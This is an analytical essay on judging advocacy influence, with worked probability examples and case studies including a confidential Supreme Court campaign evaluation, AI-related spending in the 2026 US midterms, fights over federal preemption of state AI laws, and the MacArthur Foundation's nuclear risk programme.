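In *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*, Patton (2008) applied the method to a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. Several foundations had committed more than $2 million to a final push, which lasted about nine months and combined legal work, organising in selected states, public communications and research. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a large foundation, commissioned the evaluation to find out whether spending on this kind of advocacy made any discernible difference.

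The evaluators interviewed 45 people, some several times, including the attorneys who had argued each side before the Court. They read hundreds of documents, including the briefs and opinions, more than 30 other court documents, the campaign's confidential files and over 20 scholarly works on the Court. No informant knew the whole story, so the evaluators compared accounts and went back to people when their accounts conflicted.

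They then considered two main rival explanations. One was that the justices had decided entirely on the law and their own prior dispositions. The other was that outside influences had mattered, but something other than the final push had mattered more. Patton reports that the preponderance of evidence supported neither explanation, and that the campaign "contributed significantly" to the decision.

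The interviews were extensive, and speaking to the opposing attorneys was a real safeguard. But the Court deliberates in private, and the evaluators had no access to the justices' discussions. Patton acknowledges that until justices or their clerks talk about the case, "we are left to speculate". The study relied partly on scholarship showing that justices notice what is going on in politics and the media, which makes influence more plausible in general but isn't direct evidence of it in this case. It is hard to see how the evaluators could have ruled out the first rival explanation without evidence from inside the Court, since a justice who had made up their mind years earlier would leave much the same public record as one whom the campaign had swayed.

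The second rival is difficult because the final push built on five years of groundwork and several decades of organising and litigation. Patton gives more weight to short, direct connections between events, which favours the final push over the slow earlier work. The study recognises that work and describes activists who had struggled to find funding for it. But a foundation choosing between final pushes and groundwork would want to know what each had added. Patton declined to separate the campaign's own parts, arguing that they worked as a whole, and conceded that only "an experiment conducted in parallel universes" could settle whether a cheaper campaign would have succeeded.

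An outside reader can't check any of this, because the evaluation was confidential. Part of the campaign's strategy was to keep a low profile and avoid provoking opposition. When the evaluators met the activists and funders to discuss the finished case study, the activists feared that publishing it would expose their strategy, organisation and funding, and so provoke attacks on the ruling or on related campaigns. Everyone present agreed to restrict it to the people who had run or funded the campaign. The evaluators made only paper copies, to prevent accidental forwarding, and arranged to review the restriction every year.

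The 2008 article gives the method, the verdict and a general model of a successful campaign. It leaves out the name of the case, the issue, the organisations, any detailed account of the tactics and the evidence against each rival explanation. Patton wrote that in nearly 40 years of practice this was the first well-documented success whose participants did not want the story told. Their reasons were understandable, but only people with a stake in a favourable answer could examine the evaluation's reasoning. A funder in the same position could let one or two independent reviewers, including someone sympathetic to the other side, read the full report in confidence and publish their opinion of it.

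### Whom to ask, and which campaigns to study

Most of the evidence in such studies comes from people who have reasons to misstate an advocate's influence. Advocates want credit, and their next grant may depend on it. A policymaker may thank a group because it is an ally, or because thanking it is easy and its members vote. The same policymaker may deny any influence in order to look independent, particularly if the group is controversial. Buffardi and colleagues conclude that both advocates and policymakers may overstate or understate an advocate's influence, so an evaluator doesn't know the direction of the bias.

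Evaluators also have difficulty checking one account against another. In the campaigns that Buffardi and colleagues studied, a small core of people had often worked on the same issue for much of their careers, moving between charities, governments and funders. An official deciding on a policy may once have lobbied for it, and may later fund the lobbyists. These people know a great deal, but evaluators have few other accounts to compare with theirs, and promising them anonymity is difficult when only a few people could have known what they describe.

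Evaluators can get more reliable testimony by asking policymakers what shaped the decision before naming the group under study, and seeing whether they mention it. They can also give more weight to messages written at the time than to later recollections. An opponent's admission that the group was effective is usually stronger evidence than an ally's praise, though opponents also have a motive to credit the group, because it is more comfortable to blame a loss on clever lobbying than to admit the other side had a better argument.

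Thanks from a policymaker are usually weak evidence that a group changed a decision. If a senator would thank the group with 90% probability when it had mattered and 70% when it hadn't, hearing those thanks should raise an evaluator's estimate that the group mattered from 30% to about 36%. An annual report full of such quotations is therefore very little evidence of an organisation's influence.

The choice of which campaigns to study can mislead an evaluator even when every interview is honest. Suppose a foundation funds 20 campaigns that have no effect, for bills that each have a 30% chance of passing anyway. About six will pass. Each of those six will have a history of meetings, letters and grateful legislators that makes it plausible the campaign worked, and the foundation will want to study them. The other 14 or so will have had meetings and letters too. To learn whether its campaigns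 work, the foundation should choose which ones to evaluate before it knows the results, or study failures as carefully as successes.

### Dividing the credit

When three groups sponsor a law, as with SB 53, their honest claims to credit can add up to 300% or to zero, because each group compares what happened with what would have happened if only that group had been missing.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit into shares that add up to the whole. To calculate it, an evaluator considers every order in which the sponsors could have joined the campaign one at a time. In each order, one sponsor's arrival turns a failing bill into a passing one, and a sponsor's share of the credit is the fraction of orders in which that sponsor does so. Three sponsors can join in six orders. If the bill needs all three, the last to arrive makes the difference,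 and each sponsor is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. If any two are enough, the second to arrive makes the difference, and each sponsor again gets a third.

The shares of credit are unequal when the roles are unequal. Suppose the bill needs sponsor A and at least one of B and C. A makes the difference in the four of six orders where it doesn't arrive first, so it receives two-thirds of the credit. B makes the difference only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so they receive a sixth each.

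For real campaigns, this precision is mostly illusory. The calculation requires knowing whether the bill would have passed with each possible combination of supporters. Ten actors have 1,024 combinations, and an evaluator can observe the result of only one. Each actor's share also depends on which actors the evaluator includes. If the bill needed three sponsors and a governor's signature, including the governor cuts each sponsor's share from a third to a quarter, although the sponsors did the same work. An organisation could also raise its combined share by splitting in two.

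A fair share of past credit also doesn't settle what a funder should do next. If a bill has three sponsors and any two are enough to pass it, the Shapley value gives each sponsor a third of the credit. But a funder deciding whether to support one of them in a similar campaign should care more that the bill would have passed without that sponsor. If each sponsor has a different funder and all three funders withdraw for this reason, the bill will have no sponsors left. The funders therefore need to talk to each other before deciding.

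Contribution statements avoid the arithmetic, and several can be true at once, but they don't help a funder compare two grants. A rough estimate of how much each group changed the chance of success is more useful for that. If a bill had a 50% chance of passing without a group's work and a 60% chance with it, and the bill passed, the probability that the group made the difference is 10 in 60, or about 17%, assuming its work never lost the bill any support. The estimate is a judgment, but it concerns the group's effect on the outcome, which is what the funder needs to compare.

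### Eleven defeats in November 2026

Public data on the American midterm elections of November 2026 offer a test of these ideas. Two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent money to defeat candidates as part of a wider effort to make the AI industry's political money a liability. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, scores them "11 for 11". All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets. Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the score covers ten people.

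Nine of the ten targets were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called the result the party's best since Watergate by some metrics. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a national swing toward Democrats doesn't explain his defeat well. But this is a single race, and a House member can lose for many reasons.

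A perfect record is weak evidence in a wave election. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the ten candidates had a 90% chance of losing without the ads and a 95% chance with them. The probability of ten defeats is then 35% without the ads and 60% with them, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. Even this ratio is too high, because it treats the races as independent, when one national swing can decide many of them together.

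The record of Public First, a network with large donations from the AI company Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. The network wanted stronger AI safeguards and backed candidates from both parties. Gage reports that its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, while its Republicans mostly lost. Since the results split along party lines, party probably decided the races, though the money may still have moved some votes, including in races the network's candidates lost.

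Win rates are also easy to inflate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake had also claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he won, which casts some doubt on the claim that its money decided the 2024 race.

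To credit the two groups' spending, an evaluator would have to look at vote margins instead of wins. They would compare each target with candidates from the same party whom the groups left alone, in races with a similar district, previous result, and level of spending by everyone else. The ads may have had an effect if the targets' margins fell further. If margins fell by eight points for both the targets and Republicans in comparable seats, the ads probably did little, no matter how many targets lost.

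Even a careful comparison could go wrong, because groups may pick candidates who are already in trouble, which would make useless ads look effective. Other people were also sending voters the same message. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding the industry to account. One ad attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Guardrails Alliance target in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support. AI money was also a small part of the total. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs on all sides at $72.3 million, about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* records.

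Polls don't provide a precise baseline either. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, polling averages in 14 Senate races had a typical error of 6.4 points on the final margin. If errors of that size were independent, the average for ten races would still be uncertain by about four points either way, so an effect of one or two points would be too small to detect. Comparing targets with similar candidates would remove the part of the error that all the races shared.

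Unlike most advocacy, an election campaign can be tested with a randomised trial, because it reaches thousands of voters rather than a handful of legislators. A group could choose precincts at random to receive no mailings or online ads, then compare their published vote counts with those of the other precincts. It would have to plan this before the election and accept losing some votes in the precincts it left out, which people trying to win would be reluctant to do.

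Analysts differed on whether AI decided votes at all. Hashim judged that it did not, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, thought it had probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, said that anger over data centres had contributed to Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed those victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. These views differ less than they seem to, because an issue can contribute to a victory without deciding it.

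In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, because a lifelong Democrat can name AI as a major factor and still have voted the same way without it. Local ballot measures are better evidence because people were voting directly on data centres, and they voted against them in 40 of 41. But people who object to a data centre near their home might have voted that way without any advertising. Even proof that AI swung the election would not show that these two groups caused the swing.

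A primary result is easier to interpret because a swing toward one party can't explain it. In June, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future, an industry-funded network that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could count that as a win and Public First would have to count it as a loss, even though Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, Public First's issue.

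Election spending can also work by frightening politicians. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the AI industry's money after its losses. If that is right, ads that swayed no voters could still change policy if lawmakers believe they worked. A group therefore has good reason to publicise a perfect record whether or not it earned one. An evaluator would have to look for the effect in Congress, for example in members who refuse the industry's donations or change their position on a bill after the election.

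## How should blocking a harmful bill be judged?

A group that stops a harmful bill leaves the law as it was. The group's work may have caused the bill to fail, but most attempts to change policy fail anyway, and failed ones can be revived. An evaluator therefore needs to know how likely the bill was to pass without the group's work and how long its defeat is likely to last.

### Reacting to threats and preparing for them

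Evaluators have paid less attention to defence than to new policies. *When the Best Offense is a Good Defense*, by Stachowiak and Gutierrez, draws on conversations with advocates and funders to help correct that. The advocates distinguished five types of defence, from reactions to changing circumstances to more proactive work.

*Advocacy and Policy Change TIG Week*, a shorter account by the same two consultants, describes two broad kinds of defence. Reactive defence responds to a new bill, or to an attempt to cut the funding of an earlier win. The other kind, which advocates called preventative, proactive or anticipatory defence, means planning over years to win back losses, or building the capacity for a fight they expect. Both kinds depend on relationships that advocates already have, because there is no time to make new ones once a threat appears. But advocates find it especially hard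 to raise money for defence.

Stachowiak and Gutierrez found that many of the usual interim outcomes of advocacy apply to defence too, and they add three groups of outcomes specific to it:

- **Improved policies:** nobody introduces the harmful bill, legislators vote it down, or the fight sets a useful precedent.
- **Changes in impact:** fewer people suffer harm, or people can get benefits and services with less effort.
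- **A stronger base of support:** more supporters and fewer opponents hold office, or control of a legislature changes.

It is sometimes easier to see that a harmful bill was stopped than to credit anyone for stopping it. A change in party control can stop a bill, for example, but an advocacy group rarely causes one. Credit is even harder to assign when nobody introduces the bill, because most possible bills are never introduced. To count such a case as a success, an evaluator would need evidence that somebody had meant to introduce the bill, such as a draft or a sponsor who backed out.

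### Most proposals fail anyway

The best evidence on how often lobbying changes policy comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). The researchers asked Washington lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently. Organisations that lobbied more were more likely to be sampled. The researchers then spent about four years following the resulting 98 issues, which ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments to social workers in nursing homes. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four.

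Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success. Policy stayed the same even though the sides seeking change far outnumbered those defending it and used several lobbying tactics more often. A Cato Institute review of their book notes that defenders often did not need to mobilise. An organisation that takes on only defensive fights can therefore build an impressive record without being good at them.

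Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of failing if a campaign against it is useless and an 85% chance if the campaign works. Failure is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the campaign works, so seeing the bill fail would raise an evaluator's confidence that it works from 50% to about 55%. Seeing the bill pass would lower that confidence to 33%. Even if the evaluator knew that the campaign had raised the chance of failure from 70% to 85%, the chance that it made the difference to a bill that failed would be 15 in 85, or about 18%.

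Yackee (2010), in a review of the book, asked whether change on 40% of issues within four years shows a bias towards existing policy or shows that change is frequent. For an evaluator, the choice of which cases to compare a bill with matters more. An ordinary bill with few backers may have almost no chance of passing, while a clause in a budget that the majority party is determined to pass may have a very good chance. If a clause had a 40% chance of failing without a campaign and a 60% chance with one, and it failed, the chance that the campaign caused the failure is 20 in 60, or 33%. Advocates could make their later claims more credible by writing down their estimate of the odds at the start of a campaign.

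### The attempts to override state AI laws

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was one of these dangerous clauses. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and some prominent technology leaders welcomed it, according to the Daily Herald. The House passed a version that month as part of President Trump's main budget bill. In June the Senate tied its version to $500 million in new broadband money, which only states that held back from regulating AI could receive, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

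Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists opponents of the moratorium, including legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about state laws on children's safety and privacy, and reached a compromise with Cruz. The compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children or, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, country musicians. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, as saying that the new text "does nothing to protect kids or consumers."

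By the end of 30 June, Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and was sponsoring an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

The threat came back within six months in another form. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In May Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the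 original law, but no court had yet ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC, a privacy group, argued that neither the president nor the commission had the power to preempt state law.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office wrote in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech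 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Senators were negotiating their own AI safety bill, but in September Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a split over how far it should go.

By late November 2026 the leading House bill was Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", in which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. As of early December Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

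### Was preemption harmful?

Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state and local laws was slowing the American AI industry and making it harder to compete with China. There is also a safety argument for preemption, because only three states have frontier safety laws and a federal law would cover the whole country.

The June draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and no systematic way to verify compliance. Trahan's office argued that such standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", and the draft would have let state attorneys general enforce them.

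Opponents replied that the draft would stop states from responding to new dangers. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one, and that state lawmakers had acted on technology while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Some critics also thought the draft would override more state law than its text suggested.

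Much of this dispute is about whether Congress would keep a federal standard up to date. If it would, audits that no state requires might be worth three years without new state laws on AI development. If it wouldn't, the country could be stuck with rules written for 2026 models. The 2025 moratorium was easier to judge on safety grounds because it offered no federal safety rules in return. An evaluator should not give the same credit for blocking the two proposals, because blocking the June draft also meant losing its audits, at least for a while.

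### Who could claim the 99 to 1 vote?

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium are a poor measure of how many minds advocates changed. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that Cruz "accepted defeat" and voted against his own plan. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted for removal, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine already sponsored the amendment, so advocates needed two more. The 48 votes beyond the required 51 made no difference to the result.

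With a margin that large, losing any one group's support at the last moment would not have changed the result, so by that test nobody deserves credit. But the margin is weak evidence of how close the fight had been a day earlier, when Blackburn and Cruz still had a deal. Once the deal collapsed, even the moratorium's supporters had little reason to keep defending the moratorium. The most useful question is why Blackburn changed course that Monday, and an evaluator could apply the causal tests for advocates' influence to that one decision. Blackburn might also have been following other senators, since News From The States reports that the moratorium had been losing support since its introduction.

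Many opponents had their own reasons to act. Governors wanted to keep their states' powers, attorneys general wanted to keep laws they enforce, and musicians wanted protection from AI imitations. Blackburn's stated concerns were children's safety and consumer privacy, which makes it harder for a group worried about catastrophic risk to claim that its arguments were decisive. Encode, which says it built the coalition, could still have contributed by recruiting people who would not otherwise have joined, or by alerting opponents sooner. Dated emails could show whether it did either.

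Shared credit is normal in lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues counted an average of 23 major participants per issue, about 40% of them government officials. Everyone on the same side of an issue gets the same result, so a record of wins doesn't show whether a participant was the most effective on its side or only signed a letter.

One way to compare advocacy groups' influence is to ask the people they lobbied. An Aspen Institute (2014) presentation describes the "Survey with Placebo", which asks legislators and political insiders to rate each group's influence on a decision from 1 to 7 once the result is known. The placebo is an invented organisation on the list. If it scores 3, a real group's score of 3 is not evidence of influence, because a plausible name alone can get that score. Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016) compares advocacy groups' influence on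 school reform bills in Louisiana, Tennessee and North Carolina. A similar survey of Republican Senate staff in July 2025 would have been better evidence than the press releases, though it would have measured reputation, which a group can gain by being visible.

### Votes, delay, terms, cost and lasting protection

To count the votes a campaign moved, an evaluator needs to know where legislators stood beforehand. Lobbyists often record this. One group told Baumgartner and colleagues that it had started a campaign with 223 House members firmly against its policy, 131 firmly for it and 81 mixed. Dated lists show who moved and when, but not why. They are most useful for the few legislators who could have changed the result, which in this case means a handful of Republicans.

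Delay is easier to measure. For 17 months, from the July 2025 vote to early December 2026, no act of Congress stopped states from regulating AI. California, New York and Illinois all adopted their frontier safety laws in that time. The June draft then used the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law. This suggests that the states used the delay to shape the federal debate, but other indicators are needed to judge whether their laws made anyone safer.

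The terms of preemption also softened. The original proposal was a ten-year ban on state regulation. The 2025 compromise cut this to five years, and the 2026 draft cut it to three, covered only development and added federal safety rules. By November one of its authors wanted to let stricter state laws stand. These changes may overstate the opponents' progress, because the first offer may have been a bargaining position that nobody expected to pass. A softer bill may also be more likely to become law. For example, a ten-year ban with a 10% chance of passing would amount to one expected year of preemption, while a three-year ban with a 50% chance would amount to one and a half.

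The burden a campaign places on its opponents is the least convincing measure of its success. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, days before the June draft came out still containing preemption. The advertisements may have contributed to Trahan's later call for a floor, but so may the summer's AI incidents and the midterm elections. The fight also burdens defenders such as EPIC, which has had to contest every federal move since December 2025. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between resources and results. The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on 52% of issues, so making an opponent spend more is weak evidence that the opponent will lose.

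Blocking a harmful bill should be judged mainly by whether protection lasts. The Senate vote preserved the states' power to regulate AI, but Colorado then used that power to replace its own AI law with a weaker one. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed, though Colorado's legislature had amended the law before. An evaluator who checked only whether federal preemption was blocked would miss this loss.

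### How long to wait

Blocking a proposal is a provisional result because its supporters can try again, often by another route. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbying continued after the first two years on 87 of the 98 issues they studied, and lasted at least six years on 62 of them. For example, supporters of farm trade with Cuba reintroduced their bill in every Congress from 2001 without coming close to passing it.

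Suppose a blocked bill has a 20% chance of passing in each later year. The chance that it is still blocked is 64% after two years, 41% after four and 11% after ten. The bill would pass after five years on average, so an advocate who stops a ten-year ban should claim credit for that delay rather than for ten years of protection.

Four years, or two full Congresses, is a reasonable time to wait before treating a defeat in Congress as settled. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, almost 70% of issues had seen no change after two years and about 60% had seen none after four, so roughly one in seven of the issues unchanged at two years had changed by four. For the moratorium, an evaluator could check when the current Congress ends in January 2027 and again in January 2029, when the next Congress and Trump's term both end. Coffman, Barsoum and colleagues warn in *Policy Wins Aren't Enough; We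 Need Advocacy that Builds Power* that changes in political control can reverse earlier wins, so those are also obvious times to check.

Waiting makes it easier to see whether a result lasted, but harder to say who caused it. If no preemption law exists in 2029, the 2026 elections may be a bigger reason than anything advocates did in June 2025. Memories will also have faded, and Senate staff will have changed jobs. So an evaluator should gather evidence about influence within weeks of the vote, but wait to judge how long the protection lasted.

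A funder who has to decide on a grant sooner can record the defeat as provisional and estimate how long it will hold. New events should change that estimate. A federal law that set only minimum standards would make the states' position much safer, while one that barred stricter state rules would end the protection. Even then, the 2025 campaign would deserve some credit for the time the protection lasted.

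## What did funders of nuclear arms control learn from evaluation?

Between 2014 and 2020 the MacArthur Foundation spent about $100 million on a programme to reduce nuclear risk. It hired outside evaluators, who found that the grants had done some good but saw no clear route from those results to the programme's goals. The foundation then left the field, where it had been the largest private funder. No country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evaluators could learn almost nothing about the grants from a few more years without a nuclear attack and had to look for other evidence.

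### A goal with a deadline

The programme, Nuclear Challenges, was one of four "Big Bets" that MacArthur launched under Julia Stasch, who took over the foundation in 2014. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* describes them as time-limited efforts to achieve transformative change. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the world had nearly 16,000 nuclear weapons in 2015, down from 70,000 at the height of the Cold War, but countries had not made similar cuts in their weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium and plutonium), which could fuel tens of thousands more weapons. MacArthur therefore wanted countries to stop producing this material and to eliminate their stockpiles of it.

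*2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), a report by the consultancy ORS Impact, sets out the theory of change. Grants would pay for policy research, for talks between experts and officials from rival countries, and for stronger organisations in the field. Officials would learn more about nuclear risks, and governments would keep talking. By 2025 this would help to stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, principles and habits by which countries manage nuclear risk. A stable regime would allow countries to negotiate an agreement on materials by 2030. Some grantees would also press individual countries to reduce or secure their own material.

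Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, nuclear experts feared that his administration would damage the regime, and in September 2017 MacArthur's board endorsed putting more money into protecting it. The foundation hoped to keep the main treaties and institutions stable until at least the 2020 election. Much of the work was now defensive, but MacArthur did not significantly change its approaches or the outcomes it expected.

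The grantees were not working from this plan. Several told the evaluators that they had known little about the strategy when they received their grants. Grantees had a chance to learn about the theory of change at meetings in autumn 2019, about five years after the first grants.

### Progress in the short term

Between May 2019 and June 2020, ORS Impact interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and other nuclear funders, and read grant reports and outside research. Two other organisations analysed what members of Congress said about nuclear issues and scored their legislative records over six Congresses. Gienapp and colleagues compared these sources. They acknowledged that the grants' contribution was hard to isolate, and they did not estimate what would have happened without the grants.

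The evidence was best for the early steps in the theory of change. Officials and congressional staff said they valued the grantees' advice, and some grantees' proposals appeared in legislation. MacArthur had also funded 18 fellows to work in Congress. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. But a senator who already cares about nuclear weapons is more likely to want a fellow, so the fellows may not have been the reason for the bills. Gienapp and colleagues raised the same doubt about House members who had hosted fellows and then introduced resolutions in support of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

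Attention to the issue turned out to be a poor indicator of progress. The number of legislators who regularly discussed nuclear issues online rose from 17 to 27 between 2016 and 2019, but most of the 27 took positions that did not support the regime.

The clearest successes concerned nuclear material in particular countries. Grantees had argued for years against a plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus military plutonium into reactor fuel, and the government closed the project in 2018. Officials confirmed that the grantees' research had shaped the debate. However, the projected cost had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, and that alone might have ended the project. Even this success was partly provisional, because Congress later funded work on plutonium cores for bombs at the same site.

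The evidence of influence is stronger in the case of Japan. A grantee saw in 2015 that a nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States would soon be open to renegotiation, and pressed both governments to reduce Japan's plutonium stockpile. In 2018 the Japanese government publicly recognised for the first time that the stockpile needed to be reduced, and its atomic energy commission issued a policy that included some of the grantee's specific recommendations. Former American officials confirmed the grantee's involvement and influence. Evaluators who use process tracing would call the adopted recommendations a smoking gun, provided that nobody else was making the same proposals.

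Most of the effects on the wider regime were palliative, which in Liz Ruedy's models of impact, used by the evaluators, describes work that slows a decline. Grantees ran unofficial talks between Americans and Russians when the two governments were not officially discussing nuclear issues. They also tried to preserve the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. After the United States withdrew in 2018, they concentrated on keeping European governments committed to it. One grantee recalled that funders had understood that "a slow death" of the agreement was better than a quick one.

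### How the evaluators judged "line of sight"

Gienapp and colleagues then asked whether the programme had a "line of sight" to its later goals, meaning that progress so far indicated a clear likelihood of reaching them. They checked whether progress at each step in the theory of change was enough to bring about the next one. The foundation had chosen four measures for the step due in 2025, a stable regime.

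| Measure of a stable regime | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|
| No new nuclear-armed countries | Met |
| No significant increase in the number of weapons | Met, although the United States and Russia were competing to improve theirs |
| Little or no erosion of treaties and norms | Not met: the United States had pulled out of the Iran agreement and a missile treaty with Russia, and had decided to leave the Treaty on Open Skies |
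| Policymakers regard the regime as stable | Not met |

The evaluators concluded that the regime was considerably weaker than when the programme began. They saw no clear way to reach a stable regime by 2025 unless both the political situation and the programme changed. They also saw no clear way to reach a materials agreement by 2030, because talks on a treaty to stop production had stalled and grantees seemed unable to restart them.

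Gienapp and colleagues refused to credit MacArthur's grants for the two measures that were met, the number of weapons and the number of nuclear-armed countries. MacArthur could have presented these as its success, since they are the measures closest to what people fear. But the evaluation could find no link between the grants and either number, because the grants did not directly influence them. A grantee might brief a congressional office on a treaty, but many steps lie between that briefing and another country's decision not to build a bomb.

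They were right, because the measures could hardly have changed much in the time available. Suppose one new nuclear-armed country appears every ten years on average, and suppose, very generously, that the grants halved this rate. The probability of five years without a new one is then 78% if the grants worked and 61% if they did nothing. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so five such years would raise an evaluator's confidence that the grants worked from 50% to 56%. An evaluator who thought a 1% cut in the rate more plausible would learn almost nothing.

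The world's estimated stock of highly enriched uranium fell by 55 tonnes, from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 tonnes in 2019, but each estimate could be wrong by about 130 tonnes in either direction. Gienapp and colleagues attributed changes in the stock mainly to American and Russian disposal of surplus material, and found no sign that the grants had changed global levels.

The MacArthur Foundation describes the results more favorably than its evaluators did. It writes that the evaluation found "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons", and credits grantees with contributing to incremental decreases in nuclear material around the world. The evaluators had claimed much less; they found contributions to policies in a few countries. To its credit, the foundation reports in the same passage that there was no clear path to its goals.

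### Leaving the field

MacArthur told its grantees in February 2021 that it would wind the programme down. The programme staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, explained that they did not see how they could reach their ambitious goals within the Big Bet's timeframe. John Palfrey, who had succeeded Stasch as president in 2019, also gave Inside Philanthropy a more general reason, which was that the foundation could not change with the times or support a more diverse set of grantees unless it ended programmes.

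A final "capstone" of roughly $30 million followed over three years. Chang and colleagues wrote that it would focus less on "discrete policy outcomes" and more on the field itself. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of these grants and draws on interviews with 68 people. The evaluators rated progress on a four-point scale from none through "some" and "mixed" to good.

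| Aim of the capstone grants | Amount | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power as a climate solution | $3.1 million | Some |
| Support ten of the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | Good |

These ratings are better than the 2020 findings, mostly because the aims were easier to reach. An organisation can adopt a new diversity policy on its own, and grantees in the first group had 63 such policies and practices, but an organisation cannot make the United States and Russia keep a treaty. The table does not measure changes in nuclear risk. The "good" rating for the main organisations was based on their efforts to find other funders and their positive relations with MacArthur. Nearly half had found some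 replacement money, but most still worried about whether they could continue as before.

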